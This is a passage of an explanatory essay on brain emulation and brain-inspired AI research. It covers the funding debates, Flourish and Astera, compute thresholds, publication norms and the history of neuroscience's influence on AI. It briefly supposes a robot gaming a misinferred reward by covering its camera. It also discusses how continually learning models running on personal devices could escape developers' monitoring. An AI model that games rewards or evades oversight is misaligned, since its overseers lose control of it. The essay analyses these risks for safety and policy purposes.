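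The developer also wouldn't need to get the learning rules exactly right. According to the memo, sleep loss, common drugs and even a change to one amino acid in one enzyme can alter how people learn or think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore become a noticeably different person, which would defeat its purpose, but an AI using the same rules might still learn very well. This is good evidence that a brain's learning ability would be easier to copy than its owner's character, assuming that researchers can find the rules at all.

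### Why secrecy and copying alone would probably fail

Benson-Tilsen doubts that a single well-funded laboratory could do all the work itself and keep its methods secret for the many years before it had a complete emulation. Staff move to other employers, and the mere news that something is possible encourages others to try it.

The scale of the work makes secrecy even harder. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and, at the peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers, according to the memo. Fewer than 500 people worldwide now work specifically on brain emulation, so the project would have to recruit most of its staff from outside the field.

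Another idea is to copy the brain without trying to understand it. If a machine could record every atom in a brain and a computer could simulate them all, nobody would need to know how the brain learns. No such machine exists, and proposals for making emulation practical usually leave out detail, so someone has to decide which details are safe to omit.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, has come to a similar view. He told the podcaster Paul Middlebrooks that he used to stress that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding everything about it, provided they scanned enough and knew the underlying mechanisms. He now calls that "a bit naïve", because it assumes that they have collected the right data and chosen the right model. For example, they need to know how the human hippocampus, which helps form memories, works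 in general before they can check whether a simulated one matches a particular person's. In Koene's view, emulating a person's brain requires a great deal of knowledge about human brains in general, but not an explanation of everything in that person's brain.

Byrnes agrees with Koene's conclusion, but mainly for a different reason. He thinks that emulating a person is much harder than building an AI with similar algorithms, so anyone who could do the emulation could already build the AI. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he associates the opposite view with the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher known as Davidad, though he says he may have misunderstood them.

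If Koene is right about testing, researchers can't build an emulation without learning general facts about how brains work. Some of those facts might concern only what a healthy hippocampus does, not how its synapses change. But if researchers want the emulated person to form lasting new memories, they have to test the learning rules too.

### Starting with mice, and the pace of ordinary AI

Defenders of emulation say that a sensible project would start with flies, then move on to mice and small monkeys before attempting a human, comparing each emulation with the living animal. Unlike most alignment research, this would give quick and fairly clear feedback. An emulated mouse also seems very unlikely to take over the world, however long it runs.

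Benson-Tilsen agrees about the mouse but worries that someone else could take the emulated mouse cortex, make it far larger and train it as an AI. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so a rival could be adding simulated tissue while the first team was still working on its microscopes. Nobody knows whether an enlarged mouse cortex would be highly intelligent. If it would, the animal tests offer little protection, because they show only that the emulation is safe in its original form.

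The defenders also point out that AI companies keep making progress without emulation. If governments halt AI research, nobody will be allowed to use the leaked capability, and if they don't, the companies will probably build superhuman AI anyway. Benson-Tilsen answers that a halt would never be perfectly secure. Small teams could keep finding new algorithms, and emulation research would give them more to work with.

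He also finds a tension in the defenders' plan. An emulated person could protect humanity from AI only with an ability that AI still lacked, such as rapidly improving their own mind. But researchers would have to get that ability into a computer before the emulation could use it, and others could then copy it.

This is a good answer to people who want emulation because they think AI is missing something important. It is less effective against people who value emulations for their human motives and don't expect them to be more capable than AI. One of the defenders also doubts that a detailed copy would teach anyone much. Researchers can already read every number inside a language model, and this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen can reply that developers train and enlarge language models without one.

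### Whether emulation would arrive in time to matter

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also advises against funding emulation as a safety measure, but it predicts that the research would have almost no effect on the transition, whereas Benson-Tilsen fears that it would advance AI capabilities before emulation was finished. The memo's forecast is human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, with only a few seconds of simulated behaviour even then. If AGI came first and helped, emulation would still take about another year or more, because cultured neurons need months to mature and tissue takes weeks to prepare.

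The first emulations would also be expensive. The memo estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. Each would do at most five hours of human thinking per hour. Hiring ordinary people would be far cheaper, and using AI systems would be cheaper still. The copied person might also behave as though drunk or insane if the learning rules were slightly wrong.

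The memo's calculation of the benefit is unusually explicit. It imagines a worldwide halt to AI development that gives researchers time to complete an emulation. If the halt has a constant risk h of collapsing each month, the work takes T months, and early funding saves Δ months, the chance that the saving makes the difference is about

h · Δ · e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, which means the halt lasts on average as long as the work. The memo's guess is that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months out of 12, giving a best case of 0.9%. It lowers this to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It then multiplies by a 1% chance that such a halt happens and emulations turn out to be useful, and by a 10-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time. The result is a reduction in the risk of catastrophe of about three in a million.

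The same memo guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day. The memo describes its estimate of the benefit as very stylised, and its rough calculations relied heavily on the AI system Claude.

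The small figure for the leak is an average over basic research on how brains compute, and only a small part of that research aims at emulation. Benson-Tilsen is talking about a project that has come close to emulating a mind, so the figure doesn't refute him. The memo does give reason to think few projects will get that far before AGI arrives by another route. Together, the two arguments leave little reason to fund human emulation for the sake of AI safety, unless someone expects AGI to be many decades away.

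### Whether to fund wiring maps

Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at full human emulation would probably do harm. He makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, and since 2023 has argued for funding it. He thinks the cortex's wiring mostly records what an animal has learned, so he expects a complete map to add little to what is known about how the cortex learns. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of it. In his view, most of what a wiring map could reveal about the cortex has been public for years.

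He expects the hypothalamus and brainstem to be different. He estimates that they contain a few thousand distinct groups of cells, and researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing 2,000 groups would take two centuries. A map could help researchers decide where to look first for the groups that produce compassion, especially if it also recorded which chemical signals each cell can receive, though it wouldn't identify those groups.

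Byrnes sees a further benefit if mapping gets much cheaper. If a complete human wiring map already existed, emulation might follow soon after the discovery of the brain's algorithms instead of decades later. In 2023 he thought that, with secrecy and luck, emulated people might even arrive a year or two before brain-like AGI. He added that those people might be clever but have the wrong motives if researchers didn't understand the innate drives.

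The expected dates for complete brain maps have since moved later. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a complete map of a primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the fruit fly's brain replied that mapping even a whole mouse brain within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. By 2026 Byrnes was talking about a basic human map in 2040 or 2050.

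Benson-Tilsen gives this argument some credit, but he doubts that the maps would help much with alignment, and he worries about the tools. A machine that can map the hypothalamus can also map the cortex, and a published map of either would make a partial emulation easier to build. He also distrusts this kind of argument. AI safety researchers have often said that progress on safety justified a small boost to AI capabilities, and he thinks the results have mostly been bad. He compares the funder to someone at a used-car lot who can't tell which car is the good deal, though there probably is one.

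Byrnes replies that past failures justify suspicion, but that funders must still judge each proposal on its merits. He thinks the weight placed on the harm of speeding up AI should be "high but not infinite". The two also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away. Using numbers he admits are rough, he says that shortening a 30-year pause by two years would not be worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably come sooner than Benson-Tilsen expects, and he wants slow projects such as brain mapping to start now because they can't be rushed later.

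A funder can support some parts of the field without supporting others. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, is trying to map brains and simulate them from the maps. Byrnes hopes the mapping succeeds but expects the simulation to run into problems. A grant could pay for maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem while excluding the cortex and any experiments on how synapses change. This would keep most of the benefit Byrnes describes and reduce the risk that worries Benson-Tilsen. Some risk would remain because other laboratories could still use the improved microscopes to map the cortex.

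### Compute thresholds and publication norms

Laws that regulate advanced AI by the size of the training run would mostly miss this research. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose a university group has eight modern chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days they would do

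8 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²¹

operations, about a 1,200th of the threshold. The group could test a great many candidate learning rules before reaching it.

Even the finished system might stay below the compute threshold. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match the brain's cognitive work. An AI that learned at that rate for 30 simulated years would use about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, and the first version of such a system would probably be inefficient, but a threshold designed for language models could easily be too high to cover an efficient learner.

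The Act lets the European Commission classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. But the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and it generally doesn't cover research and testing before a product goes on the market. It could therefore apply to a company selling brain-like AI, but not to the laboratory that published the algorithm a year earlier.

Byrnes thinks a law against small experiments is so unlikely that it isn't worth planning for. He notes that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere. He adds that the United States once tried to restrict the export of an algorithm and failed both in practice and in court.

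Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about informal pressure. He thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma together could delay dangerous work considerably, even though nobody can stop people from thinking about it. Researchers might become reluctant to share certain results, or ashamed of pursuing them.

A norm like this would hinder safety research. Byrnes pointed out that Benson-Tilsen had co-authored a well-known paper on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, and Benson-Tilsen agreed that it probably shouldn't have been published. Byrnes prefers a narrower test, based on whether anyone needs the result to build AGI. If they do, someone will find and publish it before AGI arrives, so publishing early mainly speeds up AGI. By this test, researchers could openly discuss how the brain calculates its rewards, but should be much more careful about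 discussing how the cortex learns from them.

Even a sensible norm would be hard to apply. Byrnes says that nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work as good for safety, and that most of them sincerely believe it. Neuroscientists who study learning in order to treat memory loss may never have considered whether their work affects AI safety.

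Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises the same difficulty for the whole field. It says there is a case for holding back the neuroscience and imaging that emulation needs until people understand the risks better, but notes that these fields have many other uses. To hold back only the risky part, a funder could ask emulation laboratories to show outside reviewers any new learning rule before publishing it. This might work for a time because the field is so small, but it wouldn't bind the far more numerous neuroscientists who study learning for other reasons.

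## The case for finding the brain's algorithm on purpose

Flourish and the Astera Institute are looking for the kind of result that Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers should be reluctant to share, and Astera intends to publish what it finds. Both believe today's AI lacks abilities that ordinary people have. They see the brain as the obvious place to look for those abilities because it is the only working example.

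In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) says that the industry's usual approach, training transformers on ever larger datasets, has produced "remarkable results", and he expects more. But he objects that nearly all the money goes to this one approach, and he fears that the field will get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change makes things worse although a much better solution lies further away. He says that AI systems can't follow long plans reliably, can't keep learning from experience as people do, and need massive datasets for tasks that a person learns from a handful of examples. The complaint about long plans now looks weakest, since AI agents have been getting steadily better at long tasks.

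### What the builders want from the brain

Flourish talks most about electricity use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company estimates one server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much, or roughly 600 watts, and that developers train large models on thousands of these cards. Flourish wants to build a complete artificial brain that needs no more than 50 watts.

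A learning algorithm alone might not match the brain's low energy use. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) attributes that low use to neurons that signal only when something happens, work in parallel, and store information where they process it. Those are features of the brain's hardware and architecture, so even a perfectly extracted learning rule could still use a lot of electricity on ordinary chips.

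Continual learning depends more on the algorithm. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, though the model can still use the current conversation or notes that another program has saved for it. A person's synapses change all day. An AI office assistant that learned this way would get better at its particular job over months, as a new employee does, without anyone retraining it.

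The builders also want AI that learns from less data. Thomas Reardon, one of Flourish's founders, thinks there is something fundamentally wrong with a system that has to "read every book ever written 20 times over" to learn English, when a baby needs only "a couple hundred thousand utterances". The business site Citybiz repeated his remarks in an article on Simplify's *Flourish AI* page. The comparison shows that a learner can manage with far less text, but the baby also sees and touches the things people are talking about, and its inherited brain makes it interested in voices and faces. Some of its advantage may therefore come from its drives or its brain's architecture, and a learning rule copied without them might need more data than Reardon hopes.

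McCaleb's last reason is safety. Nobody knows how to keep an AI's goals in line with human values when circumstances change, or how to reliably tell why a model made a particular decision. He hopes systems based on the brain will be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive".

### Flourish

Reardon and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded Flourish in 2025. Reardon helped create Internet Explorer at Microsoft and later became a neuroscientist. He also co-founded CTRL-labs, whose technology lets people control smart glasses by moving their hands. Meta bought the company in 2019. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) described talks with investors, including Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner. In June, WIRED reported that Flourish had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. Amazon's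 founder, Jeff Bezos, supplied about a fifth of the money. The other investors included Lux, Alphabet's investment arm GV and the healthcare fund Catalio.

Catalio says the idea for Flourish came from MICrONS, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies that led to the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Jacob Vogelstein, who conceived and ran MICrONS, is now Catalio's managing partner. His brother Joshua, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on neuroscience and machine learning, is another of Flourish's co-founders.

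Flourish will concentrate on cortical columns, which are small, repeated groups of cells. Because of these columns, Byrnes expects people to understand the cortex first. The company is equipping its own laboratory with electron microscopes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, it plans to study tissue at nanometre and micrometre scales, roughly from the parts of a synapse up to whole cells, and then transfer the mathematical principles it finds to silicon chips. Flourish will be able to see how a column is wired with the microscopes, but it will have to use its other experiments to find out how the column's connections change during learning.

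Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. RBC-Ukraine gives a timeline of seven to ten years for a full equivalent of the human brain. Before then, the company wants to sell a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and it is in talks with a chipmaker about a processor to run the model. It is also designing a memory system that imitates the hippocampus.

These early products could succeed without anyone having extracted an algorithm. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory, recalls that DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013 stored its past experiences and rehearsed them, an idea that came partly from hippocampal replay. DeepMind's engineers needed only the general idea and wrote the procedure themselves. If Flourish sells a phone chip that remembers its owner's habits, that will be evidence of good engineering, but perhaps not of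 an extracted algorithm.

Tech Times noted that by June 2026 Flourish had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions, and that there may be no single "core algorithm" to find. Flourish's own backers are less committed to a single algorithm than that phrase suggests. Jacob Vogelstein says the company is looking for "the algorithms underlying intelligence". If there are many, the investors may still make money, but the company would learn much less about the rest of the brain from understanding one column.

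### The Astera Institute

The non-profit Astera has funded research on brain-inspired AGI since 2020. In December 2025 Astera (2025) announced a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for working out how the brain represents faces, and promised it more than $600 million over ten years. Two months later Dileep George left Google DeepMind to lead Astera's AGI research. McCaleb put the commitment at over $1 billion for the coming decade, without saying whether this includes the $600 million.

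Tsao's programme assumes that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words. Astera admits that this is still a hypothesis. Tsao's team will record large numbers of neurons during many different sights and activities, and try to work out the units and rules. It will then stimulate neurons in patterns that, if the rules are right, should create or alter a particular perception. For example, if the team thinks it has found the patterns for "red" and "ball" and the rule that joins them, it could try to produce the perception of a red ball with no ball in the room. This is a much harder test than fitting a theory to recordings, since several theories may fit the same recordings but predict different results from stimulation.

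Even if it is correct, it would explain how the brain represents the world, but not how it learns to. George's team will work more directly on learning, and wants to build agents that adapt continually, work out which of their actions earned a rare reward, and organise memories so they can be retrieved. George has some experience of turning ideas about the cortex into software. At Numenta, Hawkins's company, he co-developed a theory of how the cortex learns. At Vicarious, he worked on a program that learned to solve text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, from about as few examples as a person would need. The task is narrow, but the result supports McCaleb's claim that ideas from the brain can reduce the need for data.

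Astera wants the two teams to exchange results and questions constantly, but the arrangement is still new. In December 2026, a year after the first announcement, The Transmitter's *Contrary to news report, Doris Tsao ‘not moving to China’* (2026) reported that Tsao still planned to leave the University of California, Berkeley, for Astera. A Hong Kong newspaper had written that she was setting up a laboratory in Hangzhou instead.

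Astera's publication policy is unusually open. It will not spend staff time or money on journal articles, and its foundation promises that "everything we fund is released openly". McCaleb argues that AGI will go better if many groups work on it than if a few keep their insights to themselves. But on its *AI Safety* page, Astera says it assesses potential harms and considers the implications before releasing code or results. If George's team finds a learning rule that makes AI much more capable, Astera could either publish it for everyone to use or break its promise by withholding it. It hasn't said how it would decide.

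The institute does take the danger seriously. It says there is "a real risk" that AI could destroy what humans care about, and it funds Simplex, a group that studies how artificial and biological networks organise information internally. It also supports Byrnes, one of three current Fellows of the Astera Foundation, along with the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the physicist Michael Nielsen. Fellows choose their own projects, so Byrnes is not working for Tsao or George. But Astera funds both a search for the brain's principles of intelligence and one of the people who have warned most persistently about what could follow. By Byrnes's own test for what to publish, Astera should be most careful with discoveries about how the cortex learns.

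### What the safety proposals need

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue at greater length in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that neuroscience could reduce the risks of AI. They start from the fact that humans are the only known generally intelligent agents. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. If researchers knew which features of the brain make these abilities possible, they might be able to build them into AI.

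The roadmap covers seven proposals and sorts their benefits using a scheme DeepMind published in 2018. The scheme's categories are robustness (responding safely to unexpected inputs), specification (giving a system the goal people intend) and assurance (being able to check that the system is working as intended). Some proposals aim at all three by simulating a human mind.

| Proposal | Intended benefit | Does it require the brain's learning rules or rewards? |
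|---|---|---|
| Copy the way sensory systems represent the world | Robustness | No |
| Train a simulated brain and body on recorded activity and behaviour | Simulation | No |
| Simulate a brain in detail from its wiring and activity | Simulation | Learning rules, if it is to form lasting memories |
| Scale up models that treat thinking as reasoning about probabilities | Simulation, assurance | No |
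| Fine-tune existing AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | No |
| Infer the brain's loss and reward functions | Specification | Rewards |
| Use neuroscientists' methods to look inside AI | Assurance | No |

A loss function is an objective that training is meant to reduce, so it works like a reward with the sign reversed. Only one of the seven proposals depends on finding the brain's losses and rewards. A detailed simulation might need learning rules, but none of the seven is mainly an attempt to discover how the cortex changes its connections. A funder who accepted the whole safety case could support nearly all of the proposed work without paying for the discovery Flourish hopes to make.

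Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that improve safety without "drastically increasing capability", and they warn that some ways of copying the brain could increase the risks. The word "drastically" leaves room for moderate increases, which Benson-Tilsen would probably count as harm. They also reject copying people in full, because humans fight wars and favour their own groups, and even choosing an admirable person as a template would raise hard questions about whose values to copy. They recommend copying only useful features, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds.

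Another difficulty, which they accept, is that neuroscience has moved too slowly to influence AI. The number of neurons researchers can record doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and about every 1.6 years with imaging. By their estimate, the computing power used in AI doubles every six to ten months. They want much larger investments in recording tools, which could eventually also help people looking for the learning algorithm.

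The chapter on loss functions in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* considers three methods for identifying the brain's loss functions. Researchers could train artificial networks on different tasks and see which task produces internal activity most like the brain's. They could infer what an animal finds rewarding from its choices and what is already known about the brain's reward system. Or they could compare species, catalogue the losses that evolution has preserved, and build agents that have them. The paper presents loss functions as an attractive target because an engineer can write one down without copying any of the tissue that computes it.

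A well-known problem with inferring a reward from behaviour is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a mouse runs to its burrow whenever a shadow passes overhead. Its brain might reward it for being in the burrow, or punish it for seeing the shadow. In the cage, both explanations predict the same run. But a robot punished for seeing the shadow could do just as well by covering its camera. The difference doesn't show in the mouse because it has few options, and a more capable system would have more. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by recording the reward circuits directly and by changing the cage, but they would want to be very sure they had the right reward before giving it to a powerful AI.

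### Marblestone and the brain's teachers

Marblestone, who also co-wrote the roadmap, thinks AI researchers have neglected rewards and other training signals. In his Asterisk essay he argues that they have "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules but know little about which signals should drive learning. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had given the brain many specific cost functions, each training a different part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

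He finds Byrnes's theory attractive partly because it suggests how a crude innate signal could come to respond to a sophisticated idea. Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which sit in the learning subsystem and try to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A simple version would add up the activity of many cortical neurons and correct itself after each attempt:

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

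Δwᵢ = η · (s − p) · xᵢ

Here x₁, x₂, ... are the activities of neurons representing learned concepts, p is the prediction, and s is the signal the steering subsystem actually sends. Suppose s is 1 when a touch triggers an innate feeling of comfort, and a small child's grandmother often hugs her in the kitchen. One neuron is active for "grandmother" and another for "kitchen". If both weights start at zero and η is 0.1, the first hug raises each to 0.1. The next time the child is in the kitchen alone, nothing comforting happens, and the weight for "kitchen" drops to 0.09. After enough hugs and enough time alone in the kitchen, the weight for "grandmother" approaches 1 and the weight for "kitchen" approaches zero. The thought of her grandmother now predicts comfort, although no gene contains any information about grandmothers.

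Marblestone cites some encouraging evidence. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where the fly learns associations. This looks more like a set of specialised training signals than a single reward. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to or further from the tutor's song, so the reward depends on a learned memory. The correction stops when the bird sings to a mate. A 2023 study in *Nature* also found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where most of the innate rules should be if the theory is right. None of this confirms the details of Thought Assessors, and Marblestone says the theory is far from validated.

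The equations above would be easy to program, but engineers lack the innate signals, s, and the cues that trigger each one. Byrnes thinks the human brain uses hundreds or thousands of these signals. Marblestone expects that finding them will require very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which might reveal what makes one friendlier than another. He also warns that even a complete understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence, and that the theory may be of little use to AI safety if language models turn out to be enough.

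If Marblestone is right about what AI has already mastered, Flourish is studying the part of the brain from which AI researchers have the least left to learn. He was less definite on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that how brains learn so much from so little might be the "quadrillion-dollar question" and that he didn't claim to know the answer. If the answer is a rich set of innate rewards, research on rewards will have the same problem as research on learning rules. A signal that makes a baby attend to voices helps the baby learn language quickly, so copying that signal could make an AI more capable without making it kinder. Work on compassion and loneliness would probably add less to capabilities than work on attention and curiosity, but researchers may not know in advance which circuit does what.

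### How much safety would come with the algorithm

Robust perception is the safety benefit most likely to come with the learning subsystem. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an artificial network misidentify it. A network that learned to see as the cortex does might make fewer such mistakes, and people might find the remaining ones easier to anticipate. But some of that robustness could depend on growing up around solid, moving objects, in which case the same algorithm trained on photographs from the web would lack it. Good perception also makes a system less prone to accidents whatever it is trying to do, even if its goal is harmful.

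A brain-like learner might also form concepts similar to a person's, which would help it understand instructions, though language models already understand most instructions quite well. Whether a system is motivated to follow them depends on how people trained it and what it finds rewarding. McCaleb hopes for AI that is aligned with how humans "think and perceive", but that doesn't include what humans want, and an extracted learning algorithm wouldn't either.

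Caution also depends on drives. A child who has burnt a hand keeps away from the stove because the burn hurt, and pain is an innate signal. A copied cortex with curiosity as its only drive would learn just as much about the stove but would have no reason to stay away from it. Cooperation also requires social instincts, which Byrnes expects people to understand last.

Tsao's work offers a better reason to expect that people could follow such a system's reasoning. If thoughts consist of a limited set of units joined by rules, and an AI built on the same principles used a similar code, its overseers might be able to read its plans before it acted on them. That would give them much more assurance, but they would need to understand the code. Copying the algorithm without that understanding could leave the system's decisions as hard to explain as a language model's.

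Two things the builders want, continual learning and low power use, could make AI harder to control. Developers can test a model with fixed weights before release and expect it to behave in much the same way afterward. A system that keeps learning may have changed a month later, and its owner may have taught it things the developer would never have allowed. A 50-watt system could run in someone's home. Companies that keep a model on their own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but they would have much less control over a model on a customer's phone. People can already download some AI models and run them privately, so neither problem would be entirely new, but Flourish's plan for a continuously learning model on consumer devices would combine them.

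Astera also argues that discovering one brain-like approach to be much more or less risky than others could steer the whole field in a safer direction. This argument doesn't assume that brain-like AI is safe. A theory might be enough to show the difference in risk. More probably, researchers would have to build a small version, train it and watch what it did, and by then they would have the algorithm. They could publish the warning and keep the method secret, but a credible report that one way of copying the cortex worked dangerously well would still direct everyone else to that approach.

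## The case that AI does not need the brain's algorithm

Flourish and Astera are betting that the brain has something AI lacks. Many AI researchers would answer that even if it does, studying brains is a slow way to get it. Engineers got AI to play Go, transcribe speech and write fluent prose by using general methods with more data and faster computers. They can look for any ability still missing the same way, without waiting for better microscopes. On this view, by the time neuroscientists work out how the cortex learns, engineers will have either found an equally good algorithm or built AI that doesn't need one.

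### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gave this view its slogan. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation had far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after a decade. A program that searches through possible chess moves improves with the extra computation, but a hand-written rule about where to put a knight does not.

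His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, and researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of chess complained that people didn't play that way. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, though its programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once told programs to look for edges or cylinders, but later switched to neural networks that learn what to look for. In each case, the built-in knowledge helped at first but later limited the program's progress.

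None of these examples involves a learning rule taken from nervous tissue. Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think". He considers the contents of minds hopelessly complex, and wants engineers to build in only the methods that can discover them. In a brain, those contents belong to the trained model. His essay is therefore a strong argument against copying the finished circuits of the visual cortex, but a weak one against copying the procedure that formed them. If that procedure kept improving with more computation, it would be the kind of method he recommends.

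The essay does give some reason to doubt that people will find such a procedure by studying intelligence closely. People have tried similar things many times and felt sure they were making progress. How much that should worry Flourish depends on what AI has gained from brain research so far.

### What AI has borrowed from brains

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that neuroscience has contributed a great deal to AI, and traced both deep learning and reinforcement learning to ideas about the brain. Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind, so the claim came from people who had built some of the best-known AI systems of the time. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, reviewed the history and disagreed. He thinks the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas have flowed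 mostly from AI to neuroscience.

They disagree partly because Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as neuroscience. That is reasonable for their purposes, since they want ideas from any source. But a company that studies brains with electron microscopes needs to know how often measurements of brain tissue have led to useful ideas.

The artificial neuron came from basic physiology and a lot of logic. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs that each count for 1, a threshold of 2 makes the unit fire only when both are active, which is logical AND, and a threshold of 1 gives OR. They knew that real neurons either fire or don't, but nobody had recorded a brain doing logic this way. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that their framework is "complete rubbish" as an account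 of how nervous systems are wired. The framework was still very productive. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that John von Neumann's 1945 design for the digital computer cited only one work, a founding paper of computational neuroscience. He drew on that paper's ideas but did not extract the computer from a brain.

Backpropagation came from mathematics, although *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* credits both psychologists and computer scientists with developing it. Some of them hoped to explain human thought.

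Convolutional networks are the best example of neural data helping AI development. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex, many of which responded only to light in a particular part of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima based a layered network on their findings in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. The recordings contributed part of the architecture but not the learning rule.

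Even the architecture departed from the recordings. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in the image, but the cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded responded to regions that differed in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Gershman argues that sharing one filter, though unrealistic, made the networks practical. Suppose a layer processes patches of 5 by 5 pixels, centred on 10,000 positions in an image. It would have to learn 250,000 weights if each position had its own filter, but only 25 if they all shared one.

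Temporal-difference learning came from psychology and mathematics, and reached neuroscience afterwards. It uses the correction δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which Byrnes uses to describe how the brain learns from reward. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto developed the method in the 1980s while also trying to explain how animals learn. For example, they wanted to explain why a dog that has learned to expect food after a bell will also come to respond to a light that precedes the bell, even if no food follows. Suppose the bell has a value of 1, the light has a value of 0, and γ is 0.9. When the bell follows the light without food, r is 0 and δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the light gains value.

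Temporal-difference learning drew on research on animals, as Hassabis and colleagues say, but that research was on behaviour. Gershman adds that Sutton and Barto's 1981 and 1990 accounts of conditioning relied on largely the same experiments, but only the second used temporal-difference learning. Their understanding of the mathematical problem had changed in between. Neuroscientists connected the method with recordings of dopamine neurons in the 1990s. Anyone who had extracted the rule from those recordings would have given AI researchers a method they had already been using for about a decade.

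Experience replay has a more complicated history, because ideas evidently went back and forth between neuroscience and AI. Recordings from the hippocampus show that patterns of activity from a recent experience recur during rest and sleep. An influential theory from 1995 holds that the hippocampus stores experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns from them slowly. Hassabis and colleagues say that this kind of theory directly inspired the memory in DeepMind's Atari player. But they also note that the theory's inventors were trying to solve a problem with artificial networks, which tend to forget one task when they learn another. Long-Ji Lin had already described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992.

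The transformer owes the brain least of all. Hassabis and colleagues traced earlier "attention" networks to studies of how primates shift their gaze and concentration from one part of a scene to the next, and one such network took a series of glimpses at an image. A transformer does something else with the same name. To update its representation of each word, it takes a weighted average over the words available to it:

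new representation of word i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers the network computes from word j, and aᵢⱼ is its estimate of how relevant word j is to word i. During training it computes these for all the words in a passage at once, whereas a primate looks at one place after another. The recent progress in language relies on these networks, called transformers, which The Transmitter describes as "un-brain-like" because they have no internal dynamics and can't tell time.

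### Whether any learning algorithm came from recordings

In this history, no widely used learning algorithm came from recording neurons and working out their learning rule. Elastic weight consolidation, published by DeepMind researchers in 2017, comes closest. Microscope studies of living mice had shown that some synapses grow when an animal learns a task and stay enlarged for months. When experimenters reversed the growth, the animals forgot the task. This suggested that brains protect old memories by making certain connections harder to change.

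The DeepMind method does the same to an artificial network that is learning a second task. In simplified form, it minimises

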